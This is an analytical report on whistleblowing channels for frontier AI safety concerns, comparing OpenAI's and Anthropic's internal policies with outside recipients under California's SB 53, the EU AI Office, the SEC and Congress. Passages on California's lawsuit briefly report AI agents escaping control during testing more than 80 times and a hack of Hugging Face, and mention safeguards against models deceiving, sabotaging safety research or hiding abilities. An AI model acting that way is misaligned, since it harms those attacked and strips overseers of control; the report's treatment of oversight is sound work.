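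A channel could meet all of these requirements and still be a poor place to report a chief executive. The company can choose who investigates, even if that person works for the accused officer, and the act sets no deadline for the investigation. The company also doesn't have to open the channel to contractors, publish its procedure or tell anyone outside how many reports it received.

### OpenAI's two tracks

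OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January 12, applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. They can report either misconduct or an AI safety concern. Misconduct means conduct that breaks a law, a regulation or company policy, and OpenAI handles a report of it as follows:

1. It aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
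2. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to a team, typically Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. If the allegation is serious, it may also notify the board's Audit Committee.
3. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy.
4. The investigator discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, then agrees on the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager".
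5. OpenAI gives the reporter an update within 30 days of the report, barring extenuating circumstances, and another message when it has resolved the matter.

The 30 days are the deadline for an update, and the investigation itself may take longer. OpenAI also warns that it may be unable to pursue a report that is too vague.

At OpenAI, an AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI prefers that staff raise these concerns in ordinary meetings, because judging them takes a lot of context. Staff can also go to Compliance or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline that OpenAI (2026) dates to April 2024. Compliance consults experts on the subject and checks whether "the right decision makers" have decided, or are deciding, with enough information. If so, it can close the matter. Otherwise it can take the concern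 to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this process is not "a formal investigation". The company sets no deadlines and promises only to tell an anonymous reporter when the review has ended.

This approach is sensible for many safety disputes. Suppose an engineer thinks a filter should stop 99 of every 100 requests for help with a bioweapon, and managers have accepted 97. Nobody has done anything wrong, and an investigator couldn't determine who is right by interviewing people. It is more useful to check that the managers had seen the data before they accepted 97.

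A review that checks only whether the right people made a decision with the right information could find nothing wrong with a deliberate cover-up. Executives who leave a failed test out of a public report may be the right people to make that decision, and may know everything about the test, but the public still lacks that information.

So the label a report gets matters a great deal, and the two categories overlap. OpenAI gives "Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as an example of a safety concern, but counts any violation of law, and any *intentional* violation of its AI safety policies, as misconduct. An employee who notices that colleagues skipped a required test usually can't tell whether they did it on purpose. An investigation would normally establish intent, but here the reporter may need to allege it to get an investigation. SB 53 offers a way around this problem. If the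 Preparedness Framework is the one OpenAI publishes to comply with the act, even an accidental breach may violate state law and therefore count as misconduct.

OpenAI does not explain who picks the track or whether a review can turn into an investigation. Compliance oversees both, so it could presumably move a report from one to the other. A careful reporter would still name the law or policy, give any reason to think the breach was deliberate, and ask for the misconduct track. For example, writing "The risk report leaves out a failed test, which I believe breaks SB 53" ought to start an investigation, whereas "I'm worried that this safeguard is weak" invites a review.

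AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) described the policy as the most comprehensive published by any frontier AI company. AIWI had made 13 recommendations on the previous version, a three-page document from October 2024, and judged that OpenAI had now met eight of them at least in part. AIWI had discussed its findings with OpenAI's leadership, who said they were already revising the policy. AIWI welcomed the separate category for safety concerns. That category seems right for the engineer with the filter, but less so for anyone reporting a cover-up.

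AIWI also found that OpenAI does not commit in the policy to the quarterly reports to directors or the monthly updates that SB 53 requires. OpenAI has to provide them anyway, but an employee who reads only the policy wouldn't know to expect them. AIWI also reads SB 53 as requiring a separate escalation route for allegations against senior leaders, but for such allegations the act only keeps the quarterly report from the accused.

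### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its safety policy

In December 2025, Anthropic published its rules for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that anonymous reports went through NAVEX, an outside company's reporting system, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the RSP. Jared Kaplan held that role at the time. Reports about the officer's behaviour went to Anthropic's president instead.

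In February 2026 Anthropic gave its staff a revised version, which it posted publicly on March 24. According to Anthropic's update log (2026), the revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations. An informal inquiry suits someone who has heard a rumour, or who doesn't know whether what they saw breaks a rule, because they can ask without accusing anyone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to investigate formal reports promptly, take proportionate corrective action if it substantiates the allegation, and document both the report and its findings. The company must update the board every quarter on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. If it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly and may also tell the public. The RSP attaches these duties to reports,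 so they may not apply to an informal inquiry.

One of the Responsible Scaling Officer's standing duties is to receive and address reports. But the officer also approves decisions to develop and deploy models, and makes judgment calls on what the RSP means. An officer could therefore end up investigating whether a release they had approved broke a rule they interpret. The RSP partly addresses this by letting staff choose among several recipients, at least one of whom must be an executive who does not report to the officer. If the report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. That is probably better than sending it to the president, as in December, although the RSP doesn't require the board member to come from outside management.

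Anthropic has revised the RSP four times since February, most recently in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. Its change logs list no change to the reporting rules, but version 3.4 did change who is likely to have something to report. Anthropic had promised to share its unredacted Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, with all staff who hold regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest of that group a minimally redacted version. The company counts on these readers to object if the public version hides too much. That still leaves many potential objectors, and Anthropic has a plausible reason for the change, since it is growing fast and some of the material is highly sensitive.

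The channel's narrow scope is a bigger weakness. It takes reports of RSP violations, but Anthropic (2026) explains on its page of voluntary commitments that it uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53. That framework covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which the RSP's risk thresholds do not. If colleagues hid the failure of a safeguard against cyberattacks, they might break state law without breaching the RSP. In December AIWI noted that Anthropic had other policies for violations of law but had not published them. The page of voluntary commitments, last updated in July 2026, lists three channels for safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting improvements, and the anonymous line for RSP violations. SB 53 also requires an anonymous route for reporting violations of the act. Anthropic may use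 the same line for both, but outsiders can't tell.

### Former staff, senior leaders and small teams

Four practical questions show how far a reporter can rely on each channel.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic (RSP breaches) | SB 53's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can former staff use it? | Expressly only where EU law requires it | The RSP promises it to "staff" | Only covered employees |
| Who investigates senior leaders? | A team with no conflict of interest | Usually the Responsible Scaling Officer; a board member also receives reports about that officer | No rule, but the accused do not get the quarterly report |
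| Does anonymity hold in a small team? | The hotline hides the sender, but details may not | The same | The process must allow anonymous reports |
| Does the company publish outcomes? | No | It may announce a serious breach, but promises no statistics | No duty to publish |

Former employees can write to either company, but neither promises those in San Francisco an acknowledgement, an update or an investigation. OpenAI's policy mentions former employees only in its EU appendix. Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage former employees from raising safety concerns publicly, which helps those who have given up on reporting to the company.

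OpenAI's conflict-of-interest check should keep an accused executive from running the inquiry, but it may not exclude an investigator whose pay or promotion depends on that executive. In the last step, the investigator must agree on the outcome with "the appropriate manager", and a chief executive doesn't have one. The board's Audit Committee would be the natural substitute, but OpenAI says only that it may notify the committee. AIWI criticizes the policy for offering no appeal and no direct route to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic has a rule for allegations against one senior person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Someone reporting the chief executive has to pick a recipient who seems independent enough.

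Anonymity is hardest to keep when few people know the facts. OpenAI states that it cannot see the metadata that would identify an anonymous user of the Integrity Line, and it can ask such a user questions without learning who they are. But suppose that only five people saw a safeguard fail on a particular day. A report that gives the date, the test and the result narrows the possible senders to those five, and interviews might narrow them further. Without these details, the report may be too vague to investigate. Better software won't solve this problem, but sharing information widely inside the company helps. For example, an Anthropic employee who noticed that a public Risk Report differed from the unredacted one would be one of at least 200 people who could have reported it.

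Neither company publishes regular figures on the reports it receives. Anthropic has informally shared some information on the channel's use, in a review of the RSP with METR, and in the December version of its policy it committed to monitoring compliance through internal and external reviews. AIWI wants companies to publish the number of reports and their outcomes, the share made anonymously, complaints of retaliation, and the share of reporters who later left. These numbers need careful reading, since a company might receive no reports because it is managed well or because its staff are too afraid to report. They would be most informative over several years, particularly if reporters kept leaving.

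### What other developers disclose

AIWI started its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025 and had more than 35 signatories by December. It grades companies only on transparency. A company reaches Level 0 by disclosing that it has a policy, Level 1 by publishing the policy, and Level 2 by also publishing evidence of how well the system works. No developer it rated had reached Level 2. The table on the campaign page still shows Anthropic as not having published, so its rating predates December 2025.

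Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies when AIWI reviewed the field in late January 2026. A month earlier, AIWI had reported that the French developer Mistral had published nothing or only fragments. All four had disclosed that they had a policy. The news site Transformer asked Meta and Google's parent Alphabet whether they would publish theirs, but neither responded (*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*). Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told the site that one AI company had sent his group a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

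AIWI's ratings leave out Microsoft and the main Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, so there is no comparable assessment of their channels. Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires companies listed in the United States, including Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, to let employees complain anonymously to the audit committee about accounting and auditing. This requirement doesn't cover a failed safety test unless the failure affects the accounts.

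Companies seem to have little to lose by publishing their reporting policies. A policy describes procedures and rights, and AIWI argues that it contains no trade secrets. Companies in other industries, including the chip-equipment maker ASML and the brewer Heineken, publish theirs. AIWI also cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, which found that 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. The strongest objection is probably that publishing a policy makes it easier to hold the company to its promises, but this is also a good reason for employees to want it published.

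The best-known scores for AI companies provide only limited information about these channels. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. A panel of experts graded companies on governance and accountability, giving Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F each. Each grade combines four indicators, so Anthropic's B is not a grade for its hotline alone.

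The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) had examined the policies more closely a year earlier. One criterion was whether a company protects staff who report the intentional deception of regulators, outside evaluators or the public, or the suppression of safety results. This conduct is very close to concealed safety misconduct, and OpenAI's current list of examples doesn't mention it by name. But the scores date from July 2025, before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI rewrote its own, so they can't be used to judge either company's current rules.

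The panel's 2026 findings on safety commitments may matter more to people who report misconduct. Its reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A channel limited to breaches of company policy, as Anthropic's published one is, covers less each time the company relaxes the policy, because nobody can report a breach of a commitment the company has withdrawn.

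### Should insiders report internally first?

OpenAI strongly encourages its staff to use internal channels so that it can understand problems early. This is a good reason to report internally when the problem is a mistake. An engineer at the company can check a test log in an afternoon and repair a safeguard the same week, while an outside authority would first have to learn what the log is and who holds it. Transformer adds that good channels could give staff an outlet for their concerns, and that executives fear staff will release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. That fear is a reason to prefer an internal report to a leak, but a much weaker reason to prefer it to a confidential report to the attorney general.

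Some evidence from other industries also suggests that internal reporting works. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and fewer serious lawsuits. The reports may not have caused this, because well-run companies may both attract more reports and break fewer laws. In a survey of over 1,200 companies by EQS, which sells whistleblowing software, a third of those that had lost money to misconduct had uncovered more than 80% of the loss through their reporting channels. AI companies may not do as well, because a misleading summary of a safety test is harder to recognize than a fraudulent invoice.

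Critics reply that the company runs the channel and has the most to lose from a report. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group that AIWI quotes, advises insiders to avoid internal channels in general, especially those run by company lawyers, who must act in the company's interest and have no duty to pass a complaint to the government. AIWI also warns that the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal law that protects people who report securities violations to the SEC, doesn't cover someone who reported only to their employer.

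According to AIWI, people who reported internally account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This is weak evidence that internal reporting is more dangerous than going to a regulator. If most reporters start inside the company, most victims of retaliation will have started there too, even if internal reporting is no more dangerous. A fair comparison would need the percentage of internal reporters and of external reporters who suffered retaliation. Internal reporting may still be riskier, because a company can't easily punish someone whose report it never hears about. In an anonymous AIWI survey, one AI insider expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". AIWI gives no figures for how many others agreed.

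The companies' case for internal reporting is stronger for honest errors and technical disagreements, while the critics are more convincing about concealment. If senior people hid a test result, they may learn from an internal report that someone knows, and have time to prepare an explanation or get rid of drafts. But insiders can use both routes. OpenAI states that its staff may go to an outside authority without telling the company first, so an employee could write to the attorney general and then to the Integrity Line on the same day. In *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), the law firm Debevoise told companies to expect pressure from external reporting, noting that the US Justice Department's incentives encourage people to report externally and quickly.

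### The invented case inside the company

Suppose first that the company in the invented case has OpenAI's rules. The woman no longer works there and lives in California, so the policy's promises don't cover her. She could still write to Compliance, but she would have to explain how she knows about the test, and the policy lists unauthorized disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct. If she forwarded the message, the company could investigate the man who sent it. Even if she removed his name, the company might identify him by working out who her friends are.

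The ex-colleague can use the hotline himself, and his wording would matter most. If he writes that the safeguard is inadequate, Compliance might find that the right executives knew about the failed test and approved the release anyway, and close the review. If he writes that someone left the failed test result out of a risk report that SB 53 requires, he has alleged a violation of law. He should then get an acknowledgement within two business days, and an investigator would have a reason to collect the test logs and drafts of the report. He doesn't need to mention that he told a friend.

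Under Anthropic's rules, he could first ask informally whether leaving out a failed test would breach the RSP. This might be wise if he isn't sure the failure was material, though asking about such a specific omission could identify him as easily as a report would. If he then reported formally, he should avoid the Responsible Scaling Officer, who may have approved the release. He could report to the alternative executive instead and state that the report concerns the officer's own conduct, which should bring in a board member. The company would then have to investigate, and the allegation would appear in the next quarterly update to the board even if nobody could substantiate it.

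This depends on what the safeguard was for. If it was meant to stop cyberattacks, the RSP might not cover it, and he would need to report a breach of SB 53 through whatever channel the company has for that. The woman would be no better off than under OpenAI's rules, because the RSP offers the process only to staff.

If he is a covered employee who has reported a breach of SB 53, either company would owe him a monthly update. It would help him to record when each update arrives and what it contains. If the updates stop, the company has broken another of its duties under the act, and he could report that to the attorney general along with the missing test result.

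## Which outside authority can take a report, and what it can do

The best outside recipient for the ex-colleague's report is California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, because only he can sue for SB 53's civil penalties. The woman who heard about the test can write to the same office. Other allegations belong with a securities regulator, an EU office in Brussels or a committee of Congress. None of these bodies has to approve a frontier model before its release, so they mostly learn of concealment afterwards, if someone tells them. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance with SB 53 and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

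### California's attorney general

Anyone can report to the California attorney general. Section 1102.7 of the Labor Code requires the office to run a whistleblower hotline for people who know of possible violations of law, and SB 53 lets covered employees use it to report catastrophic dangers. The office also takes reports online. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the office's press release about OpenAI, invites anyone with information on similar cybersecurity incidents or risks to contact the office.

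The office has few duties when a report arrives. According to LawAI, the office must refer hotline calls to the appropriate government authority, which may be the office itself, for review and possible investigation. SB 53 doesn't require it to investigate, reply to the person who made the report or meet a deadline. Section 1102.7 does require the office to keep a caller's identity confidential during its initial review, and nothing in the section makes callers give a name. LawAI's criticism that the outside channels carry no requirement of anonymity or confidentiality is therefore a little overstated for the hotline. It is less clear what protects the caller's identity after that review.

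SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, according to the full text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The exemption doesn't mention reports from other employees or outsiders, though the state's general exemption for investigation files would probably cover them.

The attorney general can subpoena documents and testimony before suing and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. But SB 53 gives him no right to test a model. To learn whether the safeguard in the invented case works, his staff would have to rely on the company's records, hire experts to examine the public version, or persuade a judge to order access.

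If Bonta proves a violation of SB 53, the court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The penalty applies to four kinds of failure: not publishing or transmitting a required document, making a false or misleading statement, not reporting an incident, and not following the company's own safety framework. Only *large* frontier developers face these penalties. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so. Bonta might still be able to sue them under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices.

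His investigation of OpenAI is the best-documented use of these powers against an AI developer. He served the subpoena at the end of September 2026 and sued less than two months later. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had disclosed fewer cases to the public, and outside researchers had found fewer, so the inquiry seems to have obtained a figure that nobody else could. The company reported these cases itself, and International Business Times UK points out that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

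Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions" about such attacks, the Los Angeles Times reports. The state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. An insider without documents could still help by telling the office which log to ask about and who owns it, because specific questions are harder to evade than general ones.

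Press accounts of the lawsuit mention no claim under SB 53. The hack of Hugging Face may have fallen outside the act's reporting duty, because the state reportedly said the hack didn't meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

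Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total depends on how the court counts violations. One violation for each of 80 incidents would come to $200,000 per defendant, but California courts can count each misleading communication separately. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits it made from them, which could cost the company more than the penalties.

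Attorneys general in other states can use their own consumer protection laws. Florida's attorney general has accused OpenAI of "suppressing internal safety warnings" about ChatGPT (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*), and someone who had seen such a warning would be an obvious witness. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a letter from several states on August 4 criticizing OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was secure. But SB 53's special protection for warnings about danger doesn't cover reports to these offices.

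### The Midas Project's allegation

The best-known public allegation of an SB 53 violation came from an outside watchdog group, the Midas Project. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

Sam Altman had said the model was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework requires safeguards for such models, intended to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently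 for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model.

OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report for the same model. That is the weakest part of its defence, because a company is hardly bound by a rule if it can decide what the rule means while applying it. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already led benchmarks for autonomous tasks. OpenAI admits it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on proxies.

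SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements, but not breaches of the framework. So OpenAI could have violated the act even if it sincerely misread its own rule, though a judge might well set a lower penalty. An insider could supply evidence the Midas Project lacked, such as how staff understood the rule before the release and whether anyone objected. If the safety team had always read the rule as OpenAI now does, the allegation would be much weaker.

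Bonta's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. His November lawsuit doesn't appear to include the allegation, and no outcome is publicly known. Anyone who files a report should expect the same silence, which may mean that investigators are working on the case or that nobody has read the report.

### California's Office of Emergency Services

The Office of Emergency Services (OES) receives reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. A report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The office must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's reports is optional. SB 53 does not guarantee anonymity for these reports either.

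Large developers also send the OES confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. Outsiders have nothing to compare those summaries with, but an employee who worked on an assessment might know that the summary left out the worst result and could report the omission.

SB 53 gives the OES no power to issue subpoenas, inspect a model or fine a developer. The office can pass incident reports to the governor, the Legislature, federal agencies or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The attorney general handles penalties, so someone who knows of an unreported incident should tell him as well.

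*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, concludes that California still needs to improve its ability to evaluate AI and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Michael Chen, who contributed to the report, has since joined the OES, so the office is gaining some of the expertise it needs.

Nobody can yet judge either office by its record, because their first annual reports under SB 53 are not due until January 1, 2027. Even then the figures will be incomplete. The attorney general need only count the covered employees' reports that his office has reviewed, and the OES need only count the incidents it has reviewed, so neither total has to include an accountant's report of a misleading risk statement.

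### When no law is broken

SB 53 protects a covered employee who tells the attorney general they believe a model could soon help someone build a biological weapon, even if the company has followed its framework and told the truth about the risk. But LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken a law, that the OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

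Bonta's nuisance claim against OpenAI might narrow this gap. Public nuisance is an old, flexible doctrine against conduct that unreasonably endangers a community, and it doesn't depend on a specific AI rule. The state argues that the potential harm from OpenAI's unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. If the court agrees, a future attorney general could try the same argument about a danger that SB 53 doesn't prohibit. That case would still be harder than Bonta's, which relies on intrusions that have already happened. A judge may be reluctant to restrain a company because of an employee's forecast.

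For now, the attorney general can pass such a warning to the governor, the Legislature or the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom has signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The order probably does not create a power to stop a dangerous model today.

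### The European AI Office

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models sold in the EU and has stronger powers over them than any other body described here. Its online whistleblower tool opened in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it to report anonymously, in any EU language, and attach documents (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Through a secure inbox, the office can ask questions without learning the reporter's name, and the reporter can follow the report's progress (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The Commission's page gives no deadline for a decision.

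People with no professional connection to the company, such as a friend who heard about misconduct from an insider, have to use a separate form. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires them to identify themselves, provide contact details and state the country where the incident occurred.

The AI Act gives the Commission three main powers to follow up a report:

- **Article 91** lets it demand the documentation that a provider must keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline.
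- **Article 92** lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the EU at large. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.
- **Article 101** allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose them for breaking the act's rules on models, giving misleading answers to an Article 91 request or refusing access under Article 92.

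A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million, several hundred times SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

The Commission could not use these powers until August 2, 2026, although the duties of model providers began to apply in August 2025. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As Kodama and Chen note, the EU Whistleblower Directive also began to protect employees who make reports under the act in August 2026, if EU law governs their contracts. The Commission's "digital omnibus" proposal of November 2025 sought to delay other parts of the act, mainly the rules for high-risk AI systems. It did not propose to delay these three articles, but anyone relying on one of them should check the act's current text.

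Article 92 also covers part of the gap that LawAI found in California. The AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk even if nobody has shown that the provider broke a rule, though an employee's report doesn't oblige it to do so.

### The Securities and Exchange Commission

The SEC takes tips about violations of federal securities law from any individual, whether or not they work for the company. A failed safety test falls under that law only if the company misled investors about it. The company doesn't have to be publicly traded. In April 2025 the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a private shopping-app company, for allegedly raising more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that human workers actually made.

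A whistleblower can report to the SEC anonymously, but anonymous filers need a lawyer to be eligible for a reward. If a tip leads to sanctions above $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money collected. No other body described here offers comparable rewards for a safety report. The SEC must generally keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. It doesn't have to investigate a tip or explain why it hasn't. Its investigators can subpoena documents and testimony once the agency authorizes a formal investigation. The SEC can then seek civil penalties, the return of profits and bans on serving as a company officer, but it has no power to evaluate a model's safety.

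The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and awarded about $255 million to 47 whistleblowers. Because the agency has so many to review, an employee of an AI company should explain in the first paragraph which statement misled investors and why it affected the value of their shares. If the tip opens with model alignment, an official who specializes in accounting fraud may not reach the relevant part.

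### Committees of Congress

Anyone can write to a congressional committee, even anonymously. The committee has no duty to reply, and its members may disclose the information at a public hearing. That could suit someone who wants publicity, but it is a serious risk for an employee who would be recognizable from the details.

Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses, though in practice the majority party controls this power. If a witness refuses to comply, the House or Senate can hold them in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. Lying to a committee can also be a crime. Congress can question a company's chief executive under oath and change the law, but it can't fine the company for concealing a test.

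AI companies may face many more subpoenas after January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that Democrats and outside groups have put AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents on their oversight agenda. They also describe a new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that plans to assess AI malfunctions. A caucus is an informal group without subpoena power, so an insider who wants the company's records examined would do better to go to a committee. It isn't yet clear which one, because incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

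LawAI doubts that SB 53's phrase "federal authority" includes members of Congress. An employee who reports a violation of law to a committee already holding an inquiry is more clearly protected, because section 1102.5 covers giving information to a public body that is conducting one. An employee warning of a danger that breaks no law would be safer telling the attorney general first.

### New York and the United Kingdom

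New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Kodama and Chen, it largely resembles SB 53, but developers must publish more detailed frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee and assess large developers and publish annual reports. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. She also has general powers to subpoena businesses in fraud investigations. The new office has no track record yet, so it would be sensible to report serious concealment to the attorney general too.

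The United Kingdom has relied on existing regulators, and no single authority has general power over frontier models. Its AI Security Institute has deep technical expertise, but it tests models by agreement with their developers and has no statutory power to demand records or impose fines. British workers can report to the regulators that whistleblowing legislation names as "prescribed persons", each for matters within its own field. The Information Commissioner, for example, can demand information about misuse of personal data and fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its turnover, whichever is higher, but no regulator has equivalent powers over an omitted bioweapons test.

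British whistleblowing law is better suited to these allegations than British authorities are. It protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and shows a danger to someone's health or safety, even if no one has broken the law. Deliberate concealment of such a danger is a separate ground for protection. A researcher in London could therefore be well protected and still struggle to find an official with power over the model.

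### The auditors under the White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. CBS News describes it as a statement of principles that commits them to "robust internal controls". They have also promised to use outside auditors.

The auditors could be very useful to someone who knows of a hidden test, if the companies let them see the test logs and speak privately with staff. But an auditor can receive only what its contract allows. It is not an investigating authority, has no subpoena power and can't fine the company that pays it. An employee who tells only the auditor may have no legal protection in California, where the law protects reports to public bodies and to certain people inside the company.

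The auditor also has little protection. Luskin (2025) points out in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that SB 53 leaves out external auditors. Financial auditing offers a better model. Under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, an auditor who finds a serious illegal act at a listed company must take it to the board if managers don't deal with it. If the board then fails to inform the SEC, the auditor must do so. A similar rule for safety audits would ensure that some findings reached an authority even if the company wanted to keep them private.

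### Choosing a recipient

The following table assumes that the company is a large frontier developer in California.

| Allegation | Send it first to | What could follow | Also consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false public statement about catastrophic risk | California attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | European AI Office, if the company sells the model in the EU |
| An unreported critical safety incident | California attorney general, with a copy to the OES | Up to $1 million per violation | New York's office, from January 2027 |
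| A breach of the company's safety framework | California attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | European AI Office |
| Investors misled about safety | SEC | Civil penalties, return of profits, bans on executives | Justice Department, if the deception looks criminal |
| A breach of a federal contract | The contracting agency's inspector general | Loss of the contract; triple damages for fraud | Justice Department |
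| A danger that breaks no law | California attorney general, if the reporter is a covered employee | A referral or a request for information; no certain power to act | European AI Office or a committee of Congress |

The same facts can fit several rows. If a company assured the Defense Department, investors and the public that a model had passed a test, three authorities could have an interest. Inspectors general can subpoena a contractor's documents. Federal law also protects contractors' employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety connected with the contract. Government work is therefore a partial exception to the lack of protection for people who report dangers that break no law.

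A report sent to the wrong body may not reach the right one. California's hotline must refer calls. The attorney general and the OES may pass on incident reports and covered employees' reports, but SB 53 doesn't require them to. The EU directive requires national authorities to forward a report they can't handle and to tell the reporter promptly that they have done so. The SEC can share a tip with other agencies but has no duty to send it to the right one.

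For a reporter, the greater risk is probably losing protection or time. A covered employee whose warning to the OES is only about danger may fall outside section 1107.1, even if the OES forwards it the next day. Someone who reports to another authority first can keep that earlier date for an SEC reward, but only by filing with the SEC within 120 days. Sending the same factual account to each relevant authority is usually safer than relying on officials to forward it.

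### Inside first, or straight to an authority?

The rules differ on whether an employee must go to the company first. California leaves the choice to the employee. New York protects a report to a public body only if the employee first made a good-faith effort to tell the employer. The employee can skip this step if the danger is imminent or if they reasonably believe that telling a supervisor would lead to evidence being destroyed or concealed. The EU directive protects people who go straight to an authority, but directs member states to encourage internal reporting where it is likely to work and carries no risk of retaliation. The SEC's 120-day rule also applies to internal reports, so an employee can give the company a chance to respond without losing priority.

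Public authorities' limited expertise is a reason for an employee to report internally first. An official who receives a vague complaint about a safeguard will probably have to ask the company to explain it, and may believe a confident but wrong answer. An internal reply could show the employee that a test had a known fault, or reveal which executive approved an omission. Either would improve a later outside report. It would also make the report more likely to get attention, since no authority has to read every tip closely.

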